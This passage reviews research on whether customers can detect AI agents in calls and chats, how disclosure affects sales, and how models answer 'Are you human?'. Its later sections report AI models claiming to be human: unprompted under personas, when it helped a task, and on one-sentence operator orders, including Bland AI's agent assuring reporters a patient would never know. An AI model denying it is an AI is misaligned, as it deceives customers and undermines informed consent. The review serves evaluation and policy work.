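When the speaker had actually finished, the three commercial systems took between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds to answer. That is faster than the 2.4 to 3.1 seconds that Popoca Moran and colleagues measured in freight calls, but here the researchers told the systems when the turn had ended, which telephone callers don't do. GPT Realtime and Gemini typically spoke for more than three times as long as the person had, and Grok for 1.4 times as long.

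Bastani and Modarressi did not ask listeners to judge whether the systems were human, so their results show which clues are available but not whether people use them. The conversations were also chatty and face to face, whereas the turns in a service call are more predictable.

For *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026), Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues collected 200 calls in which people booked or changed a flight with either a human agent or one of four voice systems. Raters compared pairs of calls and chose the agent that sounded more human. Individual raters agreed with the others 87% of the time, so the agents differed in ways that most people could hear. The 87% is not a detection rate, however, because raters can also agree that one machine sounds more human than another. Always choosing the shorter call would have matched the raters' verdict in 60% of pairs.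 This is consistent with long-windedness being a clue, but shorter calls may also have gone more smoothly.

### Live conversations on video

A video call is live and unedited, but it also shows a face. In the DeepSpeak-Agentic experiment, 80.5% of participants said, once they knew the truth, that they had recognised the agent within ten seconds. Barrington and colleagues asked what had given the agent away, and many of the clues were visual. The most common was unnatural movement, and people also mentioned odd expressions, a too-perfect appearance and lips out of step with the words. Tone of voice was the second most common clue, while slow replies ranked much lower. Participants rated the sound as more realistic than the picture.

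A telephone agent would have avoided the visual mistakes but would still have made the conversational ones. The agents said 46% more words than the humans in about the same speaking time. They could not hang up, so some calls ended in a long exchange of goodbyes. Two agents switched language partway through, one to Spanish and one to German.

The 80.5% figure may already be out of date for the best systems. Tavus, which supplied some of the faces in that experiment, announced a new video model in October 2026. Tavus' *Griffin* reports that 48% of people who spoke to it on live video calls thought it was a real person. The calls lasted one minute, and Tavus had not told participants what they were talking to. 张 (2026), in *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真*, gives the count as 26 of 54 people and reports 2.4% for the company's previous system in the same test.

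Griffin can listen and speak at the same time, so it can murmur agreement or interrupt as a person would. The jump from 2.4% to 48% is too big to be chance, but with only 54 people the true rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 62%. The test is also the vendor's own, and calculating d′ would also require a matching figure for real people. 张 reports that only a small group of trusted testers has access to this model, so customers are unlikely to encounter it yet.

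### Why text, clips and live speech give different answers

In a text conversation, the judge has little to go on but words, and language models are very good at writing in a requested style. With the right persona, they can seem more convincingly human than most real strangers do. Clips of cloned voices are convincing for a different reason. The machine only has to reproduce a sound, while someone else has usually chosen the words and nobody is waiting for a reply. That is why listeners in the Queen Mary experiments performed close to chance when judging clones.

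In live speech, the agent has to choose its words, say them with suitable feeling and start at the right moment, all within about a second. A lapse in any of these can reveal that it is a machine. The text-to-speech conversations in the study by Li and colleagues support this explanation, since machine voices passed as human more often when they did not have to improvise.

The contrast between 73% in text and 7% to 31% in speech still exaggerates the effect of the medium. Jones and Bergen used the best persona and models from a trial, while the speech systems were ordinary assistants given hasty instructions. Interrogators in the text test had to name one of two witnesses as human, whereas listeners in the speech test could reject every speaker. GPT-4.5 without a persona is a fairer comparison. Its d′ of about 0.5 is still well below the 1.5 for the speech systems, so speech seems to have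 made detection easier.

Timing is the main clue that a telephone call offers and that text and recorded clips lack, but it is ambiguous. People on service calls are used to waiting while a clerk types or looks something up, and they may blame a clumsy interruption on a bad connection.

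## What customers notice in real calls and chats

Very few researchers have asked customers, after a real service contact, whether they thought they had dealt with a person. There seem to be no such studies of reception desks, drive-through ordering or debt collection. Large field experiments with voice agents have mostly measured sales, repayments or hiring. The most quotable figures on what customers notice come from companies that sell the technology.

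### The few studies that asked

The closest thing to a direct test comes from health education. *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human* (Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a trial in which 92 American women texted with a chatbot about heart attacks. The chatbot introduced itself as HeartBot but never said it was an AI system. Four to six weeks later, the researchers asked the women whether they had texted a human or an AI chatbot, and 34% answered "human".

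With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 44%. HeartBot was weak by current standards, since the researchers had written its messages by hand, and its name contained the word "bot". However, the women had weeks to forget the details. The trial had no human texters, so we don't know how many women would have mistaken a real person for a machine. Experience with chatbots didn't seem to help. Of the women who thought HeartBot was human, 55% had used a chatbot in the month before the trial, compared with 59% of the others.

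Suzuki and colleagues asked their question without first revealing the answer, which probably matters a lot. In the simulated scam calls of *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), people already knew the caller had been an AI when they were asked whether they had suspected it, and only 3.75% said they never had.

*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) reports the reverse case, in which 179 people used what looked like a customer-service chatbot while a hidden person wrote the replies. Afterwards, 44.1% said they had not known that a human was involved, and another 29.6% had slightly suspected it but still thought a chatbot was more likely. Only 5.0% were certain of the human's involvement, and a few participants had found out because the person typing accidentally revealed it. Those who realized mentioned emojis and replies that were less formal or more impulsive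 than a chatbot's.

About three-quarters of the participants mistook a human for a machine because the setting presented the human as one. The researchers collected the data before ChatGPT came out, when people expected less of chatbots, so a fluent human should have been easier to spot then than now.

### What the big field experiments imply

Field experiments on sales offer indirect evidence. In *Machines vs. Humans*, more than 6,200 customers received highly structured sales calls from chatbots or human staff. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as proficient staff, but purchases fell by almost 80% when the chatbot disclosed at the start that it was a chatbot. Disclosure should have made much less difference if most customers could recognise the chatbot unaided, so most probably had not done so, at least before they agreed to buy.

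Yuqian Xu, Hongyan Dai and Wanfeng Yan ran a similar experiment with 11,000 Chinese truck drivers, described in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*. Adding "um", "uh" and small exclamations to the voice agent's lines raised the drivers' response rate by six to seven percentage points. The hesitations also made drivers more likely to accept a load when the agent had just said it was an AI, so they may simply have made the voice more agreeable rather than fooled drivers into thinking it was human.

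The evidence from debt collection points the other way. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese lender that randomly assigned late borrowers to AI or human callers between 2021 and 2023. They describe the synthetic voice as "easily recognized as not human", but this is their own impression, because their data are call records and repayments. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds, but they talked to it for 31 seconds less on average and were 21 percentage points less likely to promise repayment. They may have noticed that the caller was a machine and felt less obliged to it, or they may have noticed nothing and simply been talking to a less capable collector.

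Other large experiments provide even less evidence about detection. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* uses 123,946 outbound calls to compare how well different voices persuade people. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to human or AI interviewers, but the AI interviewer identified itself as an AI at the start. Five per cent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI. Applicants also rated the AI interviews as less natural, perhaps partly because they knew they were talking to an AI.

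### Twilio's 90% failure rate

The best-known vendor figure comes from *Inside the Conversational AI Revolution* by Twilio, which sells software that companies use to build AI agents. Its online survey from August to October 2025 covered 4,800 recent online shoppers in 15 countries. About three-quarters thought they could tell instantly when they were dealing with an AI agent (75% in text and 72% by voice), but 90% failed when Twilio tested them.

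The test used AI-generated voice clips, according to Twilio's press release (2025), so it belongs with the laboratory tests, not with real service contacts. Twilio does not report the number of clips, the answer options or the score expected from guessing, and without these the 90% figure is nearly impossible to interpret. If each person had heard one clip and answered "human" or "AI", guessing would have made half of them right. A 10% success rate would then mean that people were reliably wrong, far more so than in any of the clip studies.

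A more likely explanation is that passing required several correct answers. Someone who judges each clip correctly 63% of the time, a typical rate in such tests, would get five out of five right only 10% of the time. Twilio may have used another design, but the example shows how people with a moderate ability to hear the difference could produce a 90% failure rate.

The results by age have the same problem. The share who guessed correctly was 14% in Generation X (aged 45 to 60), 12% among baby boomers, 10% among millennials and 6% in Generation Z (18 to 28). Twilio says older generations were twice as good, which fits Generation X compared with Generation Z, but not boomers compared with millennials. CX Dive, a trade publication, suggests that older people are better because they spend more time on the telephone, but they may simply be more inclined to answer "AI". Twilio does not report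 the false alarm rates that could separate these explanations. In Herrmann and Cui's experiment, older listeners did worse than younger ones.

Others have also changed the meaning of the result when repeating it. In the test, 14% of people guessed correctly, but CX Dive reported that people were right "14% of the time". A later guide, Twilio's *Customer Insights Series*, presents the 90% failure rate alongside people's confidence about text agents, although the test used voices.

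### Invoca's "nearly two-thirds"

*The B2C Buyer Experience Report 2026* (2026) comes from Invoca, which sells AI messaging agents and software that analyses sales calls. It draws on a May 2026 survey of 693 Americans who had made an expensive purchase in the past year, such as a car, an insurance policy or a holiday. According to its introduction, nearly two-thirds of US consumers "can't reliably tell" whether they have been talking to AI or a person.

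The survey asked whether people had ever realised afterwards that they had been talking to AI when they thought they were talking to a human. It did not test whether they could tell the difference. *AI in Customer Experience* (Andersen, 2026), an article on Invoca's own site, gives the full breakdown.

| Answer | Share | Who might give it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, realised afterwards | 37% | People who were fooled at least once and found out |
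| Never been fooled | 49% | People who always noticed, people who never met a convincing agent, and people who were fooled and never found out |
| Not sure | 14% | People who have doubts about a past contact or do not remember |

The "nearly two-thirds" is the sum of the 49% and the 14%. Invoca counts everyone who said they had never been fooled as unable to tell, and leaves out the 37% who had been fooled. The headline figure would reach 100% if AI agents were so good that nobody ever found out they had been fooled, or so bad that nobody ever mistook one for a human.

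The 37% is roughly a minimum for the share of these buyers who have mistaken an AI agent for a person at least once, because a survey of this kind can't count the people in the middle row who still believe they spoke to a clerk. This assumes that the buyers remember correctly and were right that the agent was an AI. The 37% can't be converted into a rate per call, because Invoca did not count how many AI agents each person had dealt with.

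### When customers take staff for machines

Twilio also asked people what gives an AI agent away. The most common answers were scripted-sounding responses (42%), robotic language (41%) and generic answers (36%). Human call-centre staff have talked this way for decades, and customers now accuse them of being machines.

Slashdot's *Call Center Workers Are Tired of Being Mistaken for AI* quotes a June 2025 Bloomberg report about Jessica Lindsey, who answers calls about American Express cards for the outsourcing company Concentrix. Callers reach her after struggling with an automated menu, and when she starts reading from the approved script, they take her for another machine. Some ask whether she is an AI, and others shout for a representative.

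Lindsey, a Concentrix worker, coughs or giggles to show that she is human, and asks callers what they would like her to say as proof. Another Concentrix worker, Seth, faced 20 minutes of questions about his fishing habits, which felt to him like a test of whether he would glitch, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Call center crisis*. These proofs are weak because a voice agent can also cough or talk about fishing. Lindsey's efforts often backfire, according to Futurism, with callers yelling at her and hanging up.

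These are anecdotes, but a text helpline provides good figures. In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) examined 75,777 WhatsApp conversations between clients in India and trained human crisis counsellors. They used a language model to search for conversations in which clients suspected they were talking to AI, and found 1,157, or 1.5%. The monthly share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025.

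This is far below the false alarm rates of 28% to 44% in the experiments described earlier, but the figures are not directly comparable because Shah and colleagues could count only clients who voiced a suspicion unprompted. Others may have wondered and said nothing. Some of those who spoke up may have been reacting to the automated messages that open many chats. The helpline forbids counsellors to use AI for their replies, but the researchers could not rule out that a few did.

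Suspicion usually arose in the first half of the conversation. The most common trigger was the counsellor not answering a question directly (231 conversations), followed by repetitive replies (188), impersonal replies (161) and slow replies (110). Shah and colleagues point out that counsellors who handle several chats at once and work through standard safety questions tend to reply this way.

Most counsellors (84%) reassured the client, and over half of those clients became less suspicious. The other counsellors steered the conversation back to the client's problem, and just over half of their clients kept pressing, became frustrated or left. The counsellors chose how to respond, so some of the difference could come from the clients themselves, but ignoring the question still looks like a mistake.

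Software can add to the confusion. Some call centres use programs such as Sanas to alter a worker's accent during the call, so the customer hears processed speech even though a person is choosing the words. In chat, a person may send words that an AI tool drafted, and a customer who says "AI" about such a reply is partly right. But AI drafts do not necessarily sound more robotic. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which readers who did not know the source judged AI-assisted messages to be more human than purely human ones.

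### Why routine contacts are hard to judge

A routine call can end before a voice agent has much chance to make a mistake. The sample calls in the appendix to Xu and colleagues' paper last 32 to 56 seconds. The agent introduces itself as "the dispatcher", names a route and asks whether the truck is empty. If the driver asks about the price, it says someone will discuss that later, which a junior clerk might also say. Several drivers ask who is calling, but none asks whether the caller is a machine. In one call the agent says it is an AI, and the driver only asks what the matter is.

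A narrow topic helps the agent in the same way, as long as the customer stays on it. The debt-collection agent in Choi and colleagues' study sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories. If a reply fitted none of them, perhaps because the borrower was yelling, the agent ended the call with much the same words it used after a long silence. A human collector would probably have reacted to the yelling, so unexpected behaviour from a customer may expose an agent that sounds fine while the customer cooperates.

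Human staff who read from scripts sound more like machines. This makes it harder for customers to tell them from AI agents, which lowers d′ even if the AI agents have not improved.

Phone menus and hold queues probably affect how suspicious callers are more than how well they can tell AI from humans. After five minutes with an automated menu, a caller is more likely to think the next voice is a machine, whether or not it is one. An immediate answer in the middle of the night is a better clue that the agent is AI, because few companies could staff a line with enough people to do that.

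Speed is a less useful clue once the conversation has started. In Twilio's survey, 92% of people said AI typically replies within 30 seconds, so a very quick answer may raise suspicion, as it did in Yan and colleagues' experiment. But the helpline clients sometimes took slow replies as a sign of AI, possibly because they were already unhappy with the answers.

What the company calls its agent may matter more than any of this. The participants in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* mostly accepted the chatbot label even though a person was writing to them. A human first name or a job title such as "dispatcher" could just as strongly lead customers to mistake an AI for a person. But none of these studies varied the name alone, and a third of the women who texted HeartBot thought it was human despite its name.

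## What happens when a customer asks "Are you human?"

A customer who can't tell from the voice or the wording whether an agent is human can ask, but may not get an honest answer. An AI agent follows the instructions of the business using it. In tests, a single sentence of instruction was usually enough to stop models from disclosing that they were AI.

### Identity questions and role questions

Gausen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that a conversational AI system should always say what it is when someone asks directly. They distinguish questions about identity (what the system is) from questions about its role (the part it plays). A system can truthfully say it is a maths tutor, and by the same logic a company's agent can say it handles billing. But nothing can be both an AI system and a human, so "Are you a human?" is an identity question,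 and the agent should drop any role to answer it.

This duty does not cover indirect questions. If someone asks about the agent's childhood or how many cats it has, the agent may mention that it is an AI but does not have to. This leaves a gap, because people often use such questions to test whether they are talking to a machine.

Gausen and colleagues sorted answers into clear disclosures, claims to be human and ambiguous replies, and counted only clear disclosures as successes. An ambiguous reply might call the question a deep one, or ignore it and offer help. This strict standard makes sense for customer service because a human clerk would also say "How can I help you today?"

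### Plain assistants, human personas and orders to conceal

The researchers asked each of six text models 20 versions of the identity question under 35 sets of instructions. They ran every combination ten times, for 7,000 cases per model. For voice, they tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Hume's EVI. Asking each question in six synthetic voices raised the number of cases to 42,000.

| Instructions given to the model | How often text models disclosed |
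|---|---|
| Act as a helpful assistant | Almost always for most models, but much less often for EVI |
| Act as a named person of a given age | Under 50% for most models |
| The same, and stay in character | Less often still |
| The same, and never admit to being AI | Below 1.5% for all six |

The second row matters most for honest businesses, because the model had no instruction to lie. A company that gives its agent a human name and a personality could end up with one that denies being a machine, even if nobody intended it. Persona descriptions of about 200 words generally lowered disclosure further, and a working service agent may well have longer instructions.

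However, the personas were private individuals, such as a 20-year-old man who likes watching Netflix. An instruction to play him is a stronger reason for a model to claim to be human than an instruction only to do a job.

### When the agent has only a job

*RealityTest* (2026), a larger follow-up from the same institute, tested models in jobs such as answering a bank's customers. The models' instructions described the job but did not mention identity. The questions came from 784 people in 49 countries, who typed or recorded what they would say to find out whether they were dealing with an AI. The main test used only the direct questions and covered five languages.

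| Developer | Disclosure in text | Disclosure in speech |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 92%, Claude Opus 4.6 66%, Claude Sonnet 4 52% | Not tested |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 86%, o4-mini 28%, GPT-4o 13% | GPT-Audio 57%, GPT-Audio-Mini 48% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 55% | Not tested |
| Mistral | Voxtral Small 54%, Mistral Large 8% | Voxtral Small 48% |
| xAI | Grok 4 41% | Not tested |
| Google | Gemma 4 31%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%, Gemini 3 Flash 23%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 13% | Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%, Gemini 3 Flash 13%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 10% |
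| DeepSeek | R1 23%, V3 15% | Not tested |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B 12% | Not tested |

These rates cover every scenario in the test, including scams and AI companions. In customer service alone, the models said they were AI about 40% of the time in text and 35% in speech. For cold sales messages and calls, the figures were 29% and 22%. All the models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

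The percentages probably make the models look somewhat less honest than they were. The researchers counted requests to speak to a real person as direct identity questions, so the test would have failed an agent that responded by offering a transfer, even though that was what the customer wanted. But this can't explain the 35% of answers across the full evaluation that claimed outright to be human. Another 20% were ambiguous, and 45% disclosed that the agent was an AI.

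The medium seems to matter less than the model. The four models that took both tests disclosed 1 to 10 percentage points less often in speech. But Gausen and colleagues found that GPT-4o disclosed more often by voice than in text, and OpenAI's audio models did much better than the text version of GPT-4o in the newer test.

### What an answer is worth to the customer

The answer "I'm an AI" is nearly conclusive, since a human clerk has little reason to say it, but "I'm human" is much weaker evidence. Suppose a customer thinks there is an even chance of talking to an AI agent, human staff always say they are human, and AI agents claim to be human 35% of the time. Of every 135 claims to be human, 35 would come from AI agents, so hearing one lowers the chance that the customer is talking to an AI from 50% to 26%. If the business has told its agent to claim to be human and the agent always obeys,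 the chance stays at 50%.

An evasive reply is weak evidence of whether the customer is talking to an AI or a human. The models gave evasive replies 20% of the time, but 16% of the human counsellors on the Indian crisis helpline described earlier also avoided the question.

The wording of the question made more difference than the choice of model. In *RealityTest*, it accounted for 26% of the variation in text and 37% in speech, compared with 18% and 10% for the model. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, the best performer, disclosed that it was an AI only 40% of the time when asked the least effective questions. When the researchers repeated a question in separate runs, they usually got the same kind of answer, so a customer who gets a vague reply would probably do better to rephrase the question than to repeat it.

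It is hard to say whether customers should ask early or late, because after 20 turns of conversation the same model could disclose that it is an AI more often or less often, depending on the topic.

### Bland AI and the instruction to lie

Bland AI sells telephone agents to businesses. In June 2024, WIRED reported that users could easily set its agent to say it was human. VentureBeat's *Bland AI scores 16m to automate enterprise phone calls with agents* describes the controversy that followed.

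A failed California bill would have required bots to answer truthfully when asked about their identity. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *AB 410* (2025), recounts the test, a mock call from a dermatology office to a patient called Jessica. When the reporters suggested that Jessica might not like talking to an AI, the agent assured them that she "won't even know she's talking to an AI agent". It changed its answer only when they asked it to consider its ethical standards.

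Newer models have the same weakness. *RealityTest* took the three text models and three speech models that most often disclosed they were AI and tested them in English. With no role, these six disclosed it 75% to 91% of the time. With a role, the range fell to 52% to 78%, and adding one sentence that forbade them to say they were AI lowered it to 3% to 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 90% to below 5%.

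Wynne tested eight flagship models in *Is This a Bot?*, and all of them concealed that they were AI when an operator told them to. Seven also claimed to be human without any such instruction when doing so helped them complete the task. This is worrying for sales and debt collection, where companies measure their agents by purchases or repayments, and an honest answer might reduce either.

### Possible remedies

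No single party controls everything that would make an agent answer truthfully.

| Remedy | Who controls it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to answer truthfully | The model's developer | Current models still obey orders to conceal, and anyone can retrain a model whose files are public |
| An instruction to disclose when asked | The business | The business can leave it out or write the opposite |
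| A separate classifier that detects identity questions | The developer or the business | It misses unusual wordings, and a business that runs it can switch it off |
| Terms of use | The supplier of the model or voice platform | The supplier has to notice a breach and act on it |
| An on-screen label | The business | A telephone call has no screen, and people overlook small print in a chat |
| An audio watermark, a hidden signal in the synthetic voice | The developer adds it, and a phone network or app has to look for it | Compression can damage it, checking live speech is difficult, and a voice without one may still be synthetic |

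Training would reach the most customers, because a single developer's model may serve thousands of businesses. It can change how often models disclose that they are AI, since GPT-5.1 did so 86% of the time and the older GPT-4o 13%. The hard part is teaching a model that a business may choose the model's tone and job but may not tell it to deny being AI. Gausen and colleagues suggest training models to resist attempts to override disclosure, much as developers already do with requests for dangerous information. They warn that doing this clumsily could make a model open every reply with "As an AI", which would spoil the role play that many people want.

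A business can instruct its agent to be honest, but the wording matters. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) reports an experiment in which models played a neurosurgeon. An instruction to describe themselves truthfully produced substantially more disclosure than a general instruction to be honest.

Even a specific instruction to disclose is not fully reliable. When Gausen and colleagues told models always to disclose if asked, EVI's disclosure rate rose in text but hardly changed in voice. When the same model was also told to conceal that it was an AI, its disclosure rate stayed below 25% and was often zero. A company would need to test its own agent in the medium it uses, with many versions of the question.

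A separate classifier can check each message for an identity question and supply a fixed, truthful answer when it finds one, which avoids relying on the main model's judgment. For *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (2021), Gros, Li and Yu collected more than 2,500 ways of asking whether someone is a robot and used them to train such classifiers. The classifiers had trouble with the texting abbreviation "r u" and with "are you one?", whose meaning depends on an earlier sentence. Today's language models should handle both better. On the telephone, though, a text classifier would also depend on accurate speech recognition, and a speech-to-speech system would need a transcript that it does not otherwise produce.

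Gros, Li and Yu also had people rate possible replies, and one that clearly confirmed the system was an AI came across as very friendly. Their results held up when the system's stated purpose was help with an insurance policy. This may reassure businesses that worry a truthful answer will sound cold, though the ratings did not measure sales.

Suppliers' terms of use do not reliably stop AI agents from hiding what they are. According to Wynne, platforms' usage policies and developers' model specifications agree that people should know when they are talking to an AI. Yet every model in that test followed an instruction to hide it. Enforcing these policies therefore depends on someone checking the instructions businesses write or what their agents say on calls.

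Responsibility is also unclear, because a voice agent's voice and words may come from different companies. Platforms such as ElevenLabs let a business choose which language model writes the replies.

Gausen and colleagues also considered a standard code phrase that would make any agent disclose that it is an AI. They rejected it because customers would have to know the phrase, and dishonest operators, who would also know it, could train their agents to ignore it.

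### Customers who never ask

Any remedy that applies only when a customer asks depends on the customer becoming suspicious and saying so. *RealityTest* surveyed 503 people in the UK, and 63% said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. About nine in ten of the experiences they described were in customer service. So doubt is common, but the survey could not count the times an AI agent was convincing enough to raise no doubt.

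People who have doubts often don't ask directly. The participants who supplied the test questions had explicit instructions to find out what they were talking to, but only 31% of their responses were direct questions. Another 18% asked about the other party's life or background, the kind of question that Gausen and colleagues would let an agent answer in character. In 37% of responses, participants didn't try to test identity. Some had misunderstood the task, while others asked about the company or ended the conversation.

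Direct questions were more common in service scenarios than in dating or scam scenarios, perhaps because people worry less about offending a call centre. They are probably much rarer in real contacts, where customers haven't been told to investigate. On the Indian helpline, clients voiced a suspicion in only 1.5% of conversations.

Even someone who interviews people for a living can be slow to suspect that a caller is an AI. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a radio host in Brisbane who took a call from "Daniel", an AI agent selling property. The agent did not disclose at the start that it was an AI, and she took several minutes to realise it. A right to a truthful answer would not have helped her until she thought to ask.

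Disclosure is harder to ensure when the operator is dishonest. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, tested three commercial models with instructions to keep up a human persona, and none disclosed that it was an AI in any of 300 attempts. Gausen and colleagues argue that built-in disclosure would still help, because fraudsters would have to either risk being asked or work to suppress the answer. At present, suppressing it takes one typed sentence. Better training could make that harder, but fraudsters could still download an open model and train it not to disclose. Built-in disclosure would most help customers of ordinary companies whose agents deny being AI only because they were given a name and a job.

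## How customers behave once they are told

Companies have a commercial reason not to disclose that an agent is an AI, because some customers leave when they find out. The size of the loss varies widely. Disclosure cut sales by four-fifths on one lender's calls, but it did not reduce the interest that drivers on a freight platform showed in its loads.

### The lender's sales calls

The 80% figure mentioned earlier comes from Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*. A lender telephoned customers to offer a loan renewal, and the researchers randomly assigned each customer to one of six conditions:

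- an inexperienced member of staff
- a proficient member of staff
- a chatbot that did not disclose that it was one
- a chatbot that disclosed it before the conversation
- a chatbot that disclosed it after the conversation, but before the customer decided
- a chatbot that disclosed it after the customer had decided

The undisclosed chatbot sold as well as proficient staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff. Disclosing the chatbot before the conversation cut its sales rate by more than 79.7% in relative terms. If the undisclosed chatbot had sold to 20 customers in every 100, the disclosed one would have sold to about four and an inexperienced employee to five.

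Calls also became much shorter, but the fall in purchases remained after the researchers accounted for unanswered calls and hang-ups. Luo and colleagues attribute the fall to how customers saw the caller. Those who knew it was a chatbot were curt with it and rated it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, even though it was just as good at selling when they didn't know.

The experiment covered one product at one company, with a highly structured script, and it predates today's language models. Customers who had used AI before reacted less badly, so the penalty may well be smaller now that far more people have used it.

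### Telling customers later

Luo and colleagues found that later disclosure did less damage to sales, and they present it as a remedy. It helps the company, but the result is weak evidence about whether customers mind less when they find out late.

If customers learn that they were talking to a chatbot only after they have decided, sales recover because the disclosure comes too late to affect the decision. Disclosure between the pitch and the decision is a fairer test, since customers can still say no. By then they have heard the chatbot do its job, which may correct a low opinion of what chatbots can do. But they have also spent several minutes talking to it and may already have made up their minds. Disclosure at that point is also too late for customers who would have refused to talk to a chatbot at all.

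### The truck drivers who stayed on the line

The freight experiment introduced earlier produced very different results. Xu and colleagues tested six versions of the voice agent. The table compares three of them with the plain version, which did not disclose that it was an AI.

| Version of the voice agent | Change in drivers who responded | Change in drivers interested in the load |
|---|---|---|
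| Plain speech, with disclosure | −11.1 points | +0.8 points (within chance) |
| Hesitations and exclamations, no disclosure | +7.3 points | +13.3 points |
| Hesitations and exclamations, with disclosure | +1.8 points (within chance) | +15.0 points |

About 85% of drivers responded to the plain version, so a drop of 11 points is substantial. Yet disclosure did not reduce the share of all drivers who were interested in the load. It seems to have mostly put off drivers who would have turned the load down anyway. Among drivers who responded, interest was 7.5 points higher with disclosure, probably because fewer uninterested drivers responded.

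Interest is a weak measure, though. More than half of the interested drivers showed only low interest, and the results do not cover whether they went on to complete trips.

*Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, an article from UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School, at Xu's university, concludes that companies can be honest and still perform well if the agent sounds human. That is true in comparison with a plain agent that does not disclose that it is AI. Compared with a human-sounding agent that does not disclose, disclosure still lowered response by 5.5 points. It made no clear difference to interest, so the platform had only a small reason to conceal the AI.

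The lender may have lost so much more because its customers had to decide on a loan, whereas a driver could say yes without committing to anything.

The wording of the disclosure may also have mattered. The freight agent called itself "智能客服", literally "intelligent customer service", and then introduced itself as the dispatcher, just as the undisclosed version did. Some drivers may not have realized they were talking to an AI, although the drop in responses suggests that many did.

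### What to say in the introduction

A company that has to disclose its use of AI can still choose the wording. *Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025) is a registered trial from the University of Cologne of an AI agent that telephones customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments. In one version, the agent gives its name and the purpose of the call. In the other, it adds a sentence explaining why an AI is doing the job, for example that the customer can get an earlier appointment. The main outcome is whether the customer books. The plan also covers transfers to staff, call length and the share of calls that fail within a minute.

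The registry lists no results, and its description leaves unclear whether the first version mentions AI. If it doesn't, the extra sentence both discloses the AI and gives a justification, and the trial can't separate the two effects. All customers due for a call on a given day also go into the same group, so differences between days could be mistaken for an effect of the wording. Because the trial was to run for only 26 days, its 8,000 planned customers would provide much less information than 8,000 customers assigned individually.

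Making a disclosed agent friendlier is not a reliable remedy either. *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026) asked people to imagine a chat with an AI representative about an online order or a website problem. In one version, the representative made small talk about the flu season before getting to business, and this backfired. The freight agent's hesitations helped, perhaps because saying "um" takes no time and involves no pretence of personal interest in the customer. But the two results are hard to compare, because imagining a chat is very different from answering a call about work.

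### Disclosed agents that matched people

The most favourable result for disclosure comes from *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), which tested Javo, a chat agent made by the company Tannenbaum founded and runs. On 20 websites with staffed live chat, visitors got either Javo, which introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant, or the site's own staff. Of the visitors who engaged with Javo, 11.26% bought, booked or became a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who engaged with staff. The relative difference was 0.5%, with a confidence interval from −5.0% to +6.0%. Customer satisfaction was almost identical, at 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5.

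This tie does not rule out that disclosure reduced conversions, because no visitor got a version of Javo that didn't disclose it was an AI. Javo could have been the better salesperson but lost conversions by disclosing. It converted 21.6% more engaged visitors than a general-purpose model with the same disclosure, so skill can clearly make a big difference.

The comparison also leaves out anyone who saw the words "AI shopping assistant" and never typed a message. Tannenbaum reports that 8.07% of visitors engaged with Javo and 5.80% with staff. This is weak evidence that the label put few people off, because the Javo figure covers all 100 websites in the wider study and the staff figure covers only the 20 with live chat.

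The reporting also calls for caution. The paper does not mention registration or independent statistical review. Its plan allowed Javo to fall up to 10% short of staff and still count as no worse, but its results use a margin of 7%. Javo meets both margins, but the change needs an explanation.

The difference in cost may matter more to a business than the tie. A conversation with Javo cost $0.06, compared with $3.40 for staff. At those prices, an agent that lost 80% of its sales by disclosing that it was an AI would still cost less than a tenth as much per sale as a person. A business with plenty of prospects could make up for the lost sales by contacting more people, but a company with a fixed list of customers couldn't, and telephone calls cost more than text.

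Job interviews are another setting in which disclosed AI has done well. Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) reports the results of Jabarian and Henkel's hiring trial, in which the AI interviewer told applicants at the start that it was an AI. AI-led interviews produced 12% more job offers and 18% more job starts than interviews with human recruiters, and applicants rated them about as highly. An applicant has a strong reason to stay on the line, unlike someone who answers a sales call.

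### Do a quarter of callers hang up?

According to much-repeated figures, callers abandon about 4% of calls with human agents and nearly 25% of calls with disclosed AI. Willing (2025), in *Why AI Disclosure Could Make or Break Customer Trust*, attributes these figures to Answering Service Care, a telephone answering company that competes with AI receptionists. The article does not explain how the company obtained them, and it later quotes a company executive who puts the AI rate at "close to 30 percent".

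Even if the numbers are right, they don't isolate the effect of telling callers they are speaking to an AI, because the comparison is between AI agents and human agents. Callers might hang up on an AI agent because it misunderstands them, whether or not it has said what it is. Businesses that use AI agents may also get different kinds of calls from those that use people.

Answering Service Care uses its research to argue for disclosure. Its *Protecting Trust* reports that nearly 40% of Americans say they lose trust when a business uses AI without telling them. If so, staying silent can also hurt a business, but only when customers find out, and the experiments described earlier suggest that many never do.

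### Why customers pull back

Customers who are told an agent is an AI might reject it because they expect it to be incompetent, dislike dealing with machines, or suspect it is trying to sell them something.

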